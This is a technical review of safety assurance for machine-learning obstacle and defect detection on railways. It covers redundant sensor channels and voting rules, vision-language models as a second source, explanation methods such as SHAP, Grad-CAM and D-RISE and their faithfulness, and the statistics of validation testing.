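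To test the positions, Pavlović and colleagues took 200 samples from the videos, 90 of people on the track and 110 of people beside it. The published rates imply that the system correctly placed 81 of the 90 on the track and wrongly placed 7 of the 110 there. Most errors involved people close to a rail. These results are respectable for a detector trained on only 271 images, but they measure how well the system locates people and not how often it misses someone altogether, which is the figure that matters most for a second source. The camera was also stationary, and the team processed the video afterwards and does not claim that the system works in real time.

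### The Bremen design

A second source that misses one person in ten, or even one in 25, falls far short of a railway safety target by itself. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates what several such sources could achieve together. The design, developed mainly at the University of Bremen, is for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The paper sets the target rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

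The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, wiring and power supply. One channel uses a neural network. The other preferably uses conventional image processing without any learning. A small program called a voter compares their results:

- If either channel reports an obstacle, the voter reports an obstacle.
- If the channels give different distances, the voter uses the shorter one.
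- If they disagree for a longer period, the voter also reports a fault.

Gleirscher and colleagues then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In one branch, only one channel detects the obstacle, and a brief hardware fault in the voter suppresses the warning. In another, both channels fail together because either both cameras fail or both image programs miss the obstacle. They leave out ordinary software bugs because they assume that developers write the software to SIL 4. Fog or snow can blind both cameras, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images have no usable content, after which the train makes an emergency stop.

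The hardest part is to assign the neural network a probability of missing an obstacle. The obvious method is to show it many obstacle images and count the misses, but very small probabilities need enormous samples. Gleirscher and colleagues propose another method:

1. Analyse the network mathematically and divide the images that it classifies as obstacles into groups. Within a group, one image can change gradually into another without any change in the network's output.
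2. Draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every group has turned up at least once.
3. Suppose that there is one more group, made up of obstacles that the network does not recognise, and calculate how many draws it would take to find it with high confidence.
4. Make that many draws. If no such group turns up, conclude with the chosen confidence that the network covers every kind of obstacle.

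This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a set. If group i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

The term in round brackets is the chance that group i has turned up after about x draws. The product is the chance that all the groups have turned up, and one minus the product is the chance that at least one is still missing. With 100 equally common groups, it takes about 519 draws on average to see them all. Rare groups take much longer. If unrecognised obstacles make up one in 10,000 images, a tester needs to draw about 30,000 for a 95% chance of getting at least one. A kind of obstacle that nobody has photographed is not in the database, so no number of draws will find it.

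The paper only proposes the method and does not use it to calculate the hazard rate. Instead, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, because they concluded from published results that neither kind of channel currently gets below 2%. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of all obstacles. They also assume that an obstacle or a period of degraded images occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. This gives one module a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from these inputs, but both rates are hundreds of times higher than acceptable.

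The full design therefore has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear. The hazard occurs only if all three miss the obstacle, so its rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Using only cameras, the design is almost 300 times better than the target. Two modules would give about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and narrowly miss the target.

The result depends far more on independence than on the quality of the channels. If every channel missed one obstacle in ten, the same multiplication would give 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the target. But the rate would be over 1,000 times the target if the three modules always missed the same obstacles, because they would then be no better than one.

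Gleirscher and colleagues want to test whether the two channels in a module are independent by determining which pixels each one relied on and checking whether the two patterns are statistically related. This test is indirect, because one channel might rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, yet both might miss someone in dark clothes at dusk. Comparing the channels' misses would be more convincing, but would require enough misses to compare.

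The railway standards are another obstacle. As the paper acknowledges, EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and a network's blind spots are not random hardware faults. The paper instead uses ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which does not set numerical targets of this kind.

### A second learned model

Gleirscher and colleagues would also accept two differently trained neural networks as the two channels. A second network with its own sensor is fully a second source of information. If it shares the first network's camera, it can catch a miss caused by the first network's training, but not one caused by fog or a dirty lens.

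Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could serve as a second source of information because they do not work from a fixed list of obstacles. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a small detector that logs the people and vehicles it finds. The model normally receives this log along with selected images. If the log repeatedly contains "No objects", the system adds an instruction to ignore it and rely on the images alone. In one example, the detector found nothing in 20 images, and the vision-language model then reported a bicycle lying across a rail.

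This is the kind of miss a second source should reveal, but one example is not enough to estimate a miss rate. The model also had a strong hint, because its instruction was to find anomalies and included bicycles as something the detector often overlooks. A fair test would give the model the same instruction on many empty tracks and count how often it reports a nonexistent obstacle.

Other results from the same work show that a detector's output can easily influence a second model's answers. On multiple-choice questions about videos, the vision-language model InternVL3.5 scored 67% on its own, 75% with the log of a detector trained on railway images, and only 60% with the log of a general-purpose detector. A model meant to check a detector should therefore not receive that detector's output.

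Speed is a further problem. In the fastest arrangement tested, the system produced about 17 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 100-word explanation takes about 8 seconds, during which a train at 100 km/h travels over 200 metres. A one-word answer would be quicker, but Zhang and colleagues say such models may still be too slow for automatic train operation.

*CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general vision-language models on railway scenes. The models chose between three answers about an object's position, its movement or the threat it posed. The best, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 48%, compared with about 33% for guessing. On one set of images it recognised only 8% to 12% of the serious threats, depending on how the images were marked. It did not always treat the threats it missed as safe, since in one of the two settings it called most objects a "potential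 threat". Training on railway scenes raised the figure to between 67% and 74%.

These numbers are rough, because the published percentages suggest that the set contained only about 25 serious threats. The models were also small, with 6 to 11 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may do much better. However, the test was easier than real service, because Tian and colleagues marked each object in the image before asking about it, and nobody marks an obstacle that the first model has missed.

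For now, a general vision-language model is more useful to a person than to a braking system. If it flags a bicycle in an image, an analyst can check the image in seconds. But if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the track was clear.

### Cost, upkeep and disagreement

Adding sources costs money, and *SynRailObs* (2025) cites the higher price of lidar and millimetre-wave radar as a reason railways have been slow to adopt them. Yan and Bengtsson point out that installation and maintenance often cost much more than the hardware, especially if the work interrupts rail traffic. A wire loop under a crossing fails about once every eight years on average, so a line with 100 of them would have about one failure a month, each requiring work on the track. Lidar units beside the track are easier to reach, but many have rotating parts that can wear out or freeze.

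Maps and templates need upkeep too. If the railway moves a signal and nobody updates the map, the map will contradict a model that is working correctly.

More sources also mean more disagreements, and somebody has to decide in advance what the train does about them. Suppose that three independent sources each miss 4% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when the track is clear. The choice of rule then has a very large effect:

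| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms on clear track |
|---|---|---|
| Use one source alone | 4% | 1% |
| Brake if any of the three reports an obstacle | 0.006% | 3% |
| Brake if at least two report one | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Brake only if all three report one | 11.5% | 0.0001% |

Braking on any alarm is the safest rule if stopping is safe, but the false alarms of all the sources add up. The Bremen design has six channels, any of which can stop the train. If each raised one false alarm in 100 hours, the train would stop for no reason about every 17 hours. The published hazard rate does not include these unnecessary stops. A majority vote removes most false alarms, but it also lets two faulty sources outvote the one that has detected the obstacle. A majority vote among the three Bremen modules would raise the hazard rate to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which does not meet the target.

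A small prototype shows the same trade-off in practice. In *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026), an infrared motion sensor alone detected every intrusion but produced 39 false triggers in 40 events. Adding an ultrasonic distance sensor, with fixed thresholds for combining the two, removed all the false triggers but cut the detection rate to 85%. Replacing the fixed thresholds with a rule that weighed the confidence of both sensors raised detection to 95%, still without false triggers. The experiment is far too small to establish a safety level, but it suggests that such a rule can recover some of the lost detections.

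When sources disagree, a train could slow down rather than continue at the same speed or make an emergency stop. Yan and Bengtsson mention a degraded mode like this for weather too bad for reliable detection. If the sources agree only that the first 250 metres are clear, the train can slow to about 67 km/h, from which it can still stop in that distance, and continue while the sensors get a closer view. This delays the train by minutes but avoids blocking the line. It does not solve EPSF's smoke example, where stopping or slowing down beside a fire may itself be dangerous.

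When the learned model only informs a person, no voting rule is necessary. If the model outputs "no crack" but an ultrasonic test indicates one, a maintenance planner can send someone to examine the rail.

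## The case for examining the model itself

If an ultrasonic test reveals a crack that the model missed, the railway still does not know why the model missed it. The image may have been too dark, which better lamps would fix, or the training images may have included too few cracks of that kind, which retraining might fix. The ultrasonic test cannot show which cause is responsible, because it measures only the rail. To find out, an analyst needs access to the model, or at least the ability to run it again on altered inputs.

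Explanation tools serve this purpose, and many give the local explanations that EPSF requires for each output. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a review from the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that engineers already use explanations to debug and validate models, and that incident investigation is a newer use. The review also says that railways currently apply AI only where safety does not depend on it, so practical experience with the tools comes from less critical equipment.

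### Dividing an output among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is best suited to models that work with a list of measurements, such as temperatures and motor currents. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output. Feature i receives the share

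φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all M features, S is any group of them that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that expected output when feature i is also known. The first bracket weights each change so that the formula gives the average change over every order in which the features could become known.

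Suppose a model predicts whether the motor that moves a set of points will fail soon, using the motor current and the time the points take to move. With invented numbers:

| What is known | Expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Motor current only | 30% |
| Moving time only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

The current's share is ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 35 percentage points. The time's share is ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 25 points. The two shares add up to the full 60-point rise from 10% to 70%.

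Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division with three properties. The shares add up to the output, an absent feature has a share of zero, and a feature's share never shrinks if the model changes so that the feature matters more. The proof does not show that the shares describe how the model reached its output. In the example, the two readings add 20 and 10 points separately but 60 together. The extra 30 points come from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally, so a maintenance engineer who sees only the shares cannot tell that the combination raised the alarm.

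The number of combinations grows from four with two features to over a million with 20. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. A version called Kernel SHAP therefore tries a sample of combinations and estimates the shares by weighted linear regression. The analyst doesn't need access to the model's parameters, only the ability to run the model and some typical data to stand in for the features treated as unknown. LIME, an older tool, also fits a simple linear model around one case, but its weights do not guarantee all three properties.

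### Heat maps for images

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured layer that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, makes one from a network's internal values. A layer of an image network contains many feature maps, grids that record how strongly a certain pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ and adds the maps up:

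αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the network's score for the class in question, and ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is how much the score would change if one value in the grid rose slightly. Averaging this over the Z cells of the grid gives the weight. The program sets negative results to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

Calculating the heat map takes a fraction of a second but requires the network's weights and internal values. The map is also coarse. ResNet-50, a common image network, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A distant signal can be smaller than one cell, in which case the heat map cannot show whether the lamp or the post affected the network's output.

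Grad-CAM also explains only a single number, whereas an object detector outputs many boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, developed D-RISE for this case. It builds on Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who hid random parts of an image and recorded how a classifier's output changed. D-RISE works as follows:

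1. The analyst chooses a target, which consists of a box and a class, such as "person".
2. The program makes several thousand random masks, each of which hides about half of the image in soft-edged patches.
3. It runs the detector on every masked image.
4. For each masked image, it finds the detection most similar to the target and uses the similarity as the score of that mask.
5. It adds up all the masks, multiplied by their scores. Areas that were usually visible when the detector found the target get the highest values.

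The similarity of target t and detection j is a product:

s = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares the two lists of class probabilities, and Oⱼ is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The similarity is the product of these three factors, so a low value for any of them makes it low. If the IoU is 0.8, the cosine is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.5, the similarity is 0.36.

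D-RISE can also explain a miss. The analyst draws a box around the rock that the detector overlooked and makes it the target, and the heat map shows which areas helped or hindered a detection there. Grad-CAM, by contrast, needs an existing detection. If the detector hardly responds to the rock under any mask, however, all the D-RISE scores will be close to zero and the map will show little.

With 5,000 masks, the calculation took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, on a graphics processor that is now several generations old. At 70 seconds per image, one minute of video at ten images a second would take almost 12 hours on such a processor. That is acceptable for an in-depth study but too slow for an operator to use in service. An investigator in a hurry could choose a few images.

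### Concepts and counterfactuals

A heat map marks a place but does not identify the pattern that mattered there. If it marks a signal, the cause could be the colour of the lamp, the shape of the board or the mounting. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis, describes this as the difference between "where" and "what", and presents a method called CRAFT for the second:

1. Collect many images that the model assigned to one class, such as "stop signal", and cut them into patches.
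2. Record the network's internal values for each patch in a table A, with one row per patch.
3. Approximate A by the product of two smaller tables, U and W, without negative numbers. Each row of W is a "concept", a recurring pattern of internal values, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch.
4. Vary these amounts, run the rest of the network on the results and measure how strongly each concept affects the output.
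5. Show a person the patches in which a concept is strongest, so that the person can give it a name.

The last step is a matter of judgement. A set of patches that show red lamps at dusk could mean "red lamp" or "dusk".

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from a single output, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2, they receive 6 and 4. The program repeats this down to the pixels, but follows only the part of the score that passed through one chosen channel inside the network. It also displays example images for which that channel was especially relevant. An analyst might discover that a channel responsible for reading a signal as clear responds to a particular type of mounting. Both concept methods require access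 to the network's internals and a stock of images, so an investigator will usually depend on the manufacturer for them.

Counterfactual examples answer a more direct question, namely what would have had to be different for the output to change. A program looks for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but gives another result:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the other result

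For the points motor, the answer might be that the model would have raised no alarm if the points had moved in 3.5 seconds instead of 5. For an image, the closest x′ is often useless because slight, carefully chosen noise can change the result, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show in an example from signal classification. The search therefore has to be limited to changes that could happen on a railway, such as a different windscreen tint or the old mounting instead of the new one. An analyst can also make such changes by hand and replay the edited recording through the same version of the subsystem.

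### Access, software and independence

| Tool | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Running the model, typical data | How much each measurement raised or lowered the output |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and internal values | Which areas raised the score of a class |
| D-RISE | Running the model, all candidate boxes with their scores | Which areas supported a detection, or affected a miss |
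| CRAFT | Internal values, many images | Which recurring patterns matter for a class |
| Concept relevance propagation | Weights and internal values, example images | Which pattern contributed to one output, and where |
| Counterfactual example | Running the model, a way to make realistic changes | Which change would have altered the output |

Petsiuk and colleagues call D-RISE "black-box" because it doesn't need the model's weights, but its similarity formula uses class probabilities and confidences. A subsystem on a train may output only "obstacle" or "no obstacle", so an operator who wants to use D-RISE later should ask in the purchase contract for a test interface that provides these values.

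Analysts can use existing software for these methods. Xplique, an open-source package that Fel and colleagues published in 2022, offers heat maps, concept methods and some tests in one interface. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still recommend it in 2026. Quantus, by Hedström and colleagues, applies more than 30 measures to test explanations produced by other software. Both are research software, not qualified railway safety tools, so an investigator should archive the exact version with the results.

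Explanation tools are not independent of the model in most senses. They depend on its parameters and use the same recorded input, so any distortion in an image affects them too. Their own code may contain nothing learned, but they process the outputs or internal values of a learned model. They can be independent only in organisation, because an investigator can run some of them without the manufacturer. Since the tools rely on the same model and input, no explanation can confirm that an output was correct. A heat map centred on the signal could accompany either a correct reading of "stop" or a wrong reading of "clear".

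### Railway uses so far

According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, railway companies use local explanations with production-grade models that detect and recognise trackside signals in images (Staino and colleagues, 2022) and with models that classify defects in pictures of wheel treads (Trilla and colleagues, 2021). Wheel defects suit the method because a technician can look at the area the explanation marks and see whether there is a defect.

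More of the published work concerns maintenance data. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts faults from live sensor data from Porto metro trains. The system explains each prediction with a chart and a text that names the sensors with abnormal readings. The paper reports accuracy over 99% and an F-measure over 98%. The F-measure combines the share of real faults found with the share of alarms that were right.

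To prepare the data, the program calculates six statistics, such as the average and the spread, over four time windows for every analogue sensor, so one sensor can become 24 features. Many of these are near-duplicates, and a later step removes some. The explanation may be reliable about which sensor mattered but less so about which statistic or time window.

*Explaining Decision-Making in Railway Route Decision Using SHAP And Machine Learning* (2025), by engineers at the University of Birmingham, uses SHAP to explain train routes chosen with XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees. SHAP shows how much features such as track changes and train status contributed to each choice. The paper reports better explainability and reliability in a preliminary test in the Derby area, but it was still awaiting publication in April 2026. A poor route choice mainly causes delay, because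 the interlocking still blocks conflicting routes.

A survey from this month, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), recommends that researchers report interpretability and response time along with accuracy, and weigh errors by their consequences. This implies that many do not yet do so.

SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that ended in September 2025, went further and tried to build explanation into the train's equipment. In its railway case, deep learning detects people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, and conventional safety software surrounds it. The research centre Ikerlan simulated the inputs and outputs, so it did not have to buy expensive devices. According to AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), the project hoped to provide evidence for certification and to allow diagnosis while the train is running.

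CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's progress report up to March 2024, describes how this diagnosis works. One check detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only on people. Another estimates whether the model can be trusted on familiar inputs, and a third detects images that contain too little information, such as when objects overlap. These checks are useful in service because they flag doubtful outputs, but they do not explain why the model produced them. In that respect they resemble limit monitors more than SHAP or D-RISE.

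The project's demonstration also lets AI influence the decision but not make it alone, and engineers can replace the inference, supervision and diagnosis blocks separately, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). SAFEXPLAIN (2025) published the software in October 2025 with what it calls "toy" examples from space, rail and road, so other teams can try the design. However, these examples give little evidence of how many wrong outputs the diagnosis would catch on a real line.

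### Does the explanation match the calculation?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which is dangerous in an investigation because investigators may accept it and stop looking too early.

Correlated features are a common cause. Stiff points raise both the motor current and the moving time. To estimate what the model would output if only the current were known, SHAP has to fill in the time. Lundberg and Lee define the calculation with times that occur at that current, but their practical approximations can treat the features as independent. The program then pairs a high current with ordinary moving times. These combinations are rare, so the training data may include none, and the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

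Filling in realistic values also has a drawback. Suppose a model receives readings from two identical sensors, A and B, but uses only A. Since B always shows the same value, knowing B is as good as knowing A. If the output rises from 10% to 70%, this version of SHAP credits 30 points to each sensor, while the version that assumes independence credits all 60 to A. Both follow the Shapley formula, but an investigator who does not know which version the software uses could blame a sensor that had no influence. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suspect a similar distortion in a published model of how passengers choose between express and local trains, because the model's nine features are probably correlated. They want engineers to record and verify the mathematical assumptions behind an explanation whenever safety or regulation depends on it.

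Different tools can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, after a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues. Sometimes both explanations are right. For example, a detector might recognise a person from either the head or the legs. A tool that covers one small area at a time will mark neither, because one of them is always visible. D-RISE sometimes hides both at once, so it will mark both. An analyst who knows how the tools work can explain this contradiction, but many others have no such simple cause.

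Researchers have developed several tests of faithfulness:

- In a randomisation test, they replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers. The explanation should change completely. Petsiuk and colleagues recount an earlier study in which the heat maps of some widely accepted methods hardly changed, so those maps mainly reflected the outlines in the picture. D-RISE passed the test, as its maps became unintelligible.
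- In a deletion test, they remove the supposedly most important pixels first and see how quickly the model's score falls. An insertion test adds them to an empty image instead. RISE matched or outperformed other methods on these tests, including some with access to the network's inside.
- In a pointing test, they count how often the hottest point of the map lies on the object.
- With planted markers, they train a model to rely on an artificial mark in the image, so that they know the right explanation in advance. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE did better at finding such marks than methods made for classifiers.

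The pointing test is weaker than it seems because it rewards maps that look plausible. D-RISE showed that detectors use an object's surroundings, such as the tap when detecting a sink or the poles when detecting skis. A map that marks the tap is faithful but fails the test. On a railway, a detector might recognise a person by the platform behind them and miss the same person on open track, which an investigator would want to know. Deletion tests have a weakness too, since an image with grey holes is unlike anything the camera records. A dark patch over the rails could look like an obstacle.

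Passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model, not that it is complete. Planted markers give stronger evidence, though a single conspicuous mark is easier to find than the many faint cues that may cause a real error.

There is less evidence for object detectors than for classifiers, and the D-RISE tests used everyday photographs. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, counted about 376 publications a month on explainable AI and object detection in early 2025, up from 89 in 2022. They list newer methods such as BODEM and D-CLOSE but still describe research on explaining detectors as limited. A railway cannot assume that a tool that works on everyday photographs will also work on small, distant objects at dusk, so it would have to repeat the tests on its own detector, preferably with planted errors.

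Fel also reports in the thesis that heat maps were sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but of little use to people in complex ones. Their effect on human judgement is a separate question from their faithfulness to the model. The thesis presents EVA, which Fel describes as the first heat-map method with formal guarantees.

An investigator should probably treat the heat map as a hypothesis and test it by replay, as this is likely the most dependable procedure. If the map suggests that the new mounting caused the misreading, the investigator can put the old mounting into the image and run the subsystem again. If the reading is then correct, the mounting did affect the output, whatever the quality of the heat map. The edit can introduce errors, so the investigator should also make a similar edit elsewhere in the image and check that it does not change the reading.

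### What 15 experts expected

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews, held between January and March 2024, with 15 specialists in explainable AI (XAI), certification or both. Many had successfully used explanation tools to find errors in models, to check during development whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and to understand their data. They often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability. Projects failed when the intended users could not understand the explanations, when experts had no time to look at them, or when repeated runs gave different results.

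They expected much less from explanations in certification. One group thought explanations would have little influence, because performance thresholds matter more or because explanations of complex models can never be robust enough. The other group saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least not without user studies.

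Two interviewees raised a problem that applies directly to EPSF's approval process. Certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume the evidence is true. But an explanation can be false even when nobody intended to deceive. Fresz and colleagues add that a dishonest manufacturer could produce almost any explanation it liked, even with established methods. An assessor would therefore have to examine how the explanation was produced, which takes specialist knowledge that many assessors lack.

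The participants were few, came from the researchers' own professional networks and were all from or living in German-speaking countries. But they work with such tools and might be expected to promote them, which makes their doubts more credible. Some standards are more favourable to such tools. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether a model relies on relevant data, and Fresz and colleagues say this analysis can be part of the pass-or-fail criteria.

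### Models that need no separate explanation

Critics of explanation tools can reply that engineers should instead choose a model they can read. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take this position for safety-related projects. They regard an explanation added after training as a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself. They consider models that are interpretable by design to be currently the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation.

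A small decision tree, for example, might test whether the motor current exceeds 6 amperes and, if so, whether the points took longer than 4 seconds to move. The path through the tree is the complete calculation, so it is always a faithful explanation of the model's decision, but it can still mislead the analyst about the railway. If current and time rise together, training may put either one at the top of the tree almost by chance. The analyst then learns which reading the model used, but not which motor fault caused that reading.

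As an example from a regulated field, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the expert system in ELEKTRA, the interlocking with a safety bag. People wrote its rules, so it shows that readable programs can do this job but not that readable learned models can. The options differ greatly from task to task:

| Railway task | Readable model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking commands in an interlocking | Written rules | Nothing is learned from data |
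| Planning maintenance of points | Decision tree, linear model | Possibly less accurate than large groups of trees |
| Finding faults in sensor data | Decision tree, learned rules | Calculated features can be hard to interpret |
| Choosing routes | Small decision tree | Many trains and tracks make the tree large |
| Classifying an obstacle already located in an image | Prototype network | Only partly readable |
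| Finding distant obstacles in a whole image | None in practical use | Too many pixels and possible shapes |

Even in maintenance, researchers do not always use readable models. García-Méndez and colleagues mention a 2019 system for railway switches in which Allah Bukhsh and colleagues used decision trees, but also random forests and gradient-boosted trees. These combine too many trees for anyone to follow, and the team used LIME to explain the results. A railway that wants a readable model should first measure how much accuracy it would lose. If a single tree finds nearly as many faults as 500 trees, the railway has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of an explanation tool.

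For images, the nearest equivalent is a part-prototype network. It compares areas of a new picture with typical parts, or prototypes, taken from the training images, and adds up the similarities to choose a class. It can display the matching parts, so a person can see which training example made the network classify something as a pedestrian. *Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) applies this method to obstacles and pedestrians in OSDaR23, a German dataset recorded from a train. Carefully varying the training images improved the results and produced visually robust prototypes. But an ordinary neural network still calculates the similarities, so it can match two areas because of a shadow or a texture when a person assumes it matched the legs.

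Another design, the concept bottleneck, makes a network first identify named features, such as a head or legs, and then derive the class only from those. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes using one in cars as a monitor to check the pedestrians reported by an object detector. On a train, the same kind of monitor could flag possible false alarms, but not objects the detector missed, and an engineer could see which feature was absent.

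## The case for validating the model beforehand and keeping it within its limits

Before a new type of axle counter enters service, engineers test it until they know how often it miscounts the wheels that pass over it. After that, signallers rely on its counts without checking each one. Some engineers want to treat learned models the same way. They argue that if tests show a model is good enough within its operating domain, and a limit monitor detects when the train leaves that domain, nobody needs a separate tool to judge individual decisions. An operator who overruled such a model might even do more harm than good.

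The answer to the first half of Q4.3 would then be "no", and the railway would not have to pay for a second source. But the tests have to cover the conditions the train will meet in service, and the monitor has to recognise any conditions the tests did not cover. safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, examined both problems in unusual detail.

### How many tests are enough

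In the safe.trAIn project, the obstacle detection system may fail on at most 1% of demands, which are occasions when there is something to detect. In the talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025), a Siemens engineer on the project, equates this failure rate with 1 − recall, where recall is the share of obstacles that the system detects. The failure rate does not count false alarms.

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. If a system fails on a share p of demands, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is no more than 1%, a tester needs enough trials that a system at the limit would pass only one time in 20:

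0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

If the tester allows one failure, the number of trials rises to 473. The 299-trial test allows none, so a system that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half of what the target permits, has only a 22% chance of passing it. A manufacturer should therefore plan a longer test that permits a few failures, or build a model that is far better than the target.

When a function's target is a failure rate per hour, the tester needs hours without failure instead of trials. At a rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of running T hours without one is e^(−λT). For λ = 10⁻⁹, the strictest target for railway functions, that chance falls to 5% after about 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand trains running day and night about 342 years. Testing alone cannot show that any device meets such a target, so engineers normally prove the design instead.

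Whether the 1% target is easier to meet than an hourly target depends on how often trains encounter obstacles, because the hourly rate of missed obstacles is the failure rate per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour. A system that misses 1% of obstacles meets a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if the train encounters an obstacle at most once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. At the two demands a day that Gleirscher and colleagues assumed, a 1% failure rate would produce over 8,000 times as many dangerous failures as that target allows. Zeller justifies the target per demand by noting that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so the safety case also needs good evidence of how rare they are.

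The origin of the 1% is not entirely clear either. Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system under Regulation 402/2013, where the aim is to be as good overall as a driver. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list the same figure under explicit risk estimation. They doubt that a driver makes a good reference. A common simple assumption is that a person makes one error in 1,000 hours, which would be a demanding standard for a camera system. But they also cite 2024 work by Lahneche and colleagues in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

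Those figures measure different things. A driver may see a tree at once and still be too close to stop. A learned model could likewise achieve 99% recall on test images but prevent few collisions, because many of its detections come too late. A trial should therefore count as a success only if the detection comes early enough for the train to react, which is also how EPSF defines an accurate output.

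### Why "representative" is the weak point

The calculation assumes that the tester draws the trials at random from the demands the train will meet in service, but nobody has a list of those future demands. Examples of people and trees on the track are rare, and a railway cannot put volunteers in front of a moving train to get more.

A test can give a misleading result if its mix of conditions differs from the mix in service. Suppose that a model misses 0.2% of obstacles in daylight and 6% at dusk. If 5% of the test scenes show dusk, the model misses about 0.5% of the obstacles in the test. If 20% of real encounters happen at dusk, it misses almost 1.4% in service and exceeds the target. A rare condition that accounts for 0.5% of encounters has a 22% chance of being absent from 299 random trials, in which case the test would not show whether the model fails every time that condition occurs.

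The trials must also be independent. At ten images a second, 299 images are half a minute of video, and if they all show the same person in the same coat, they amount to little more than one trial. Repeated retraining can also produce a model that passes by chance. If a developer makes 20 versions that each miss 1% of obstacles and gives each a fresh set of 299 trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A safety case should therefore report every attempt, including the failures.

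One remedy is to divide the operating domain into small parts, called "micro operational design domains", and test each one. Schleiss and colleagues introduced these in 2022, and Thomas and Conrad recommend them. Each part gets its own requirement, such as detecting a person on straight track in light rain, and the tester checks that the training and test data both contain enough examples of it. This reveals gaps but requires many trials, since fifty parts with 299 trials each need 14,950 independent trials. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues conclude in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) that a conservative statistical test of such a system would take an impractically high number of samples.

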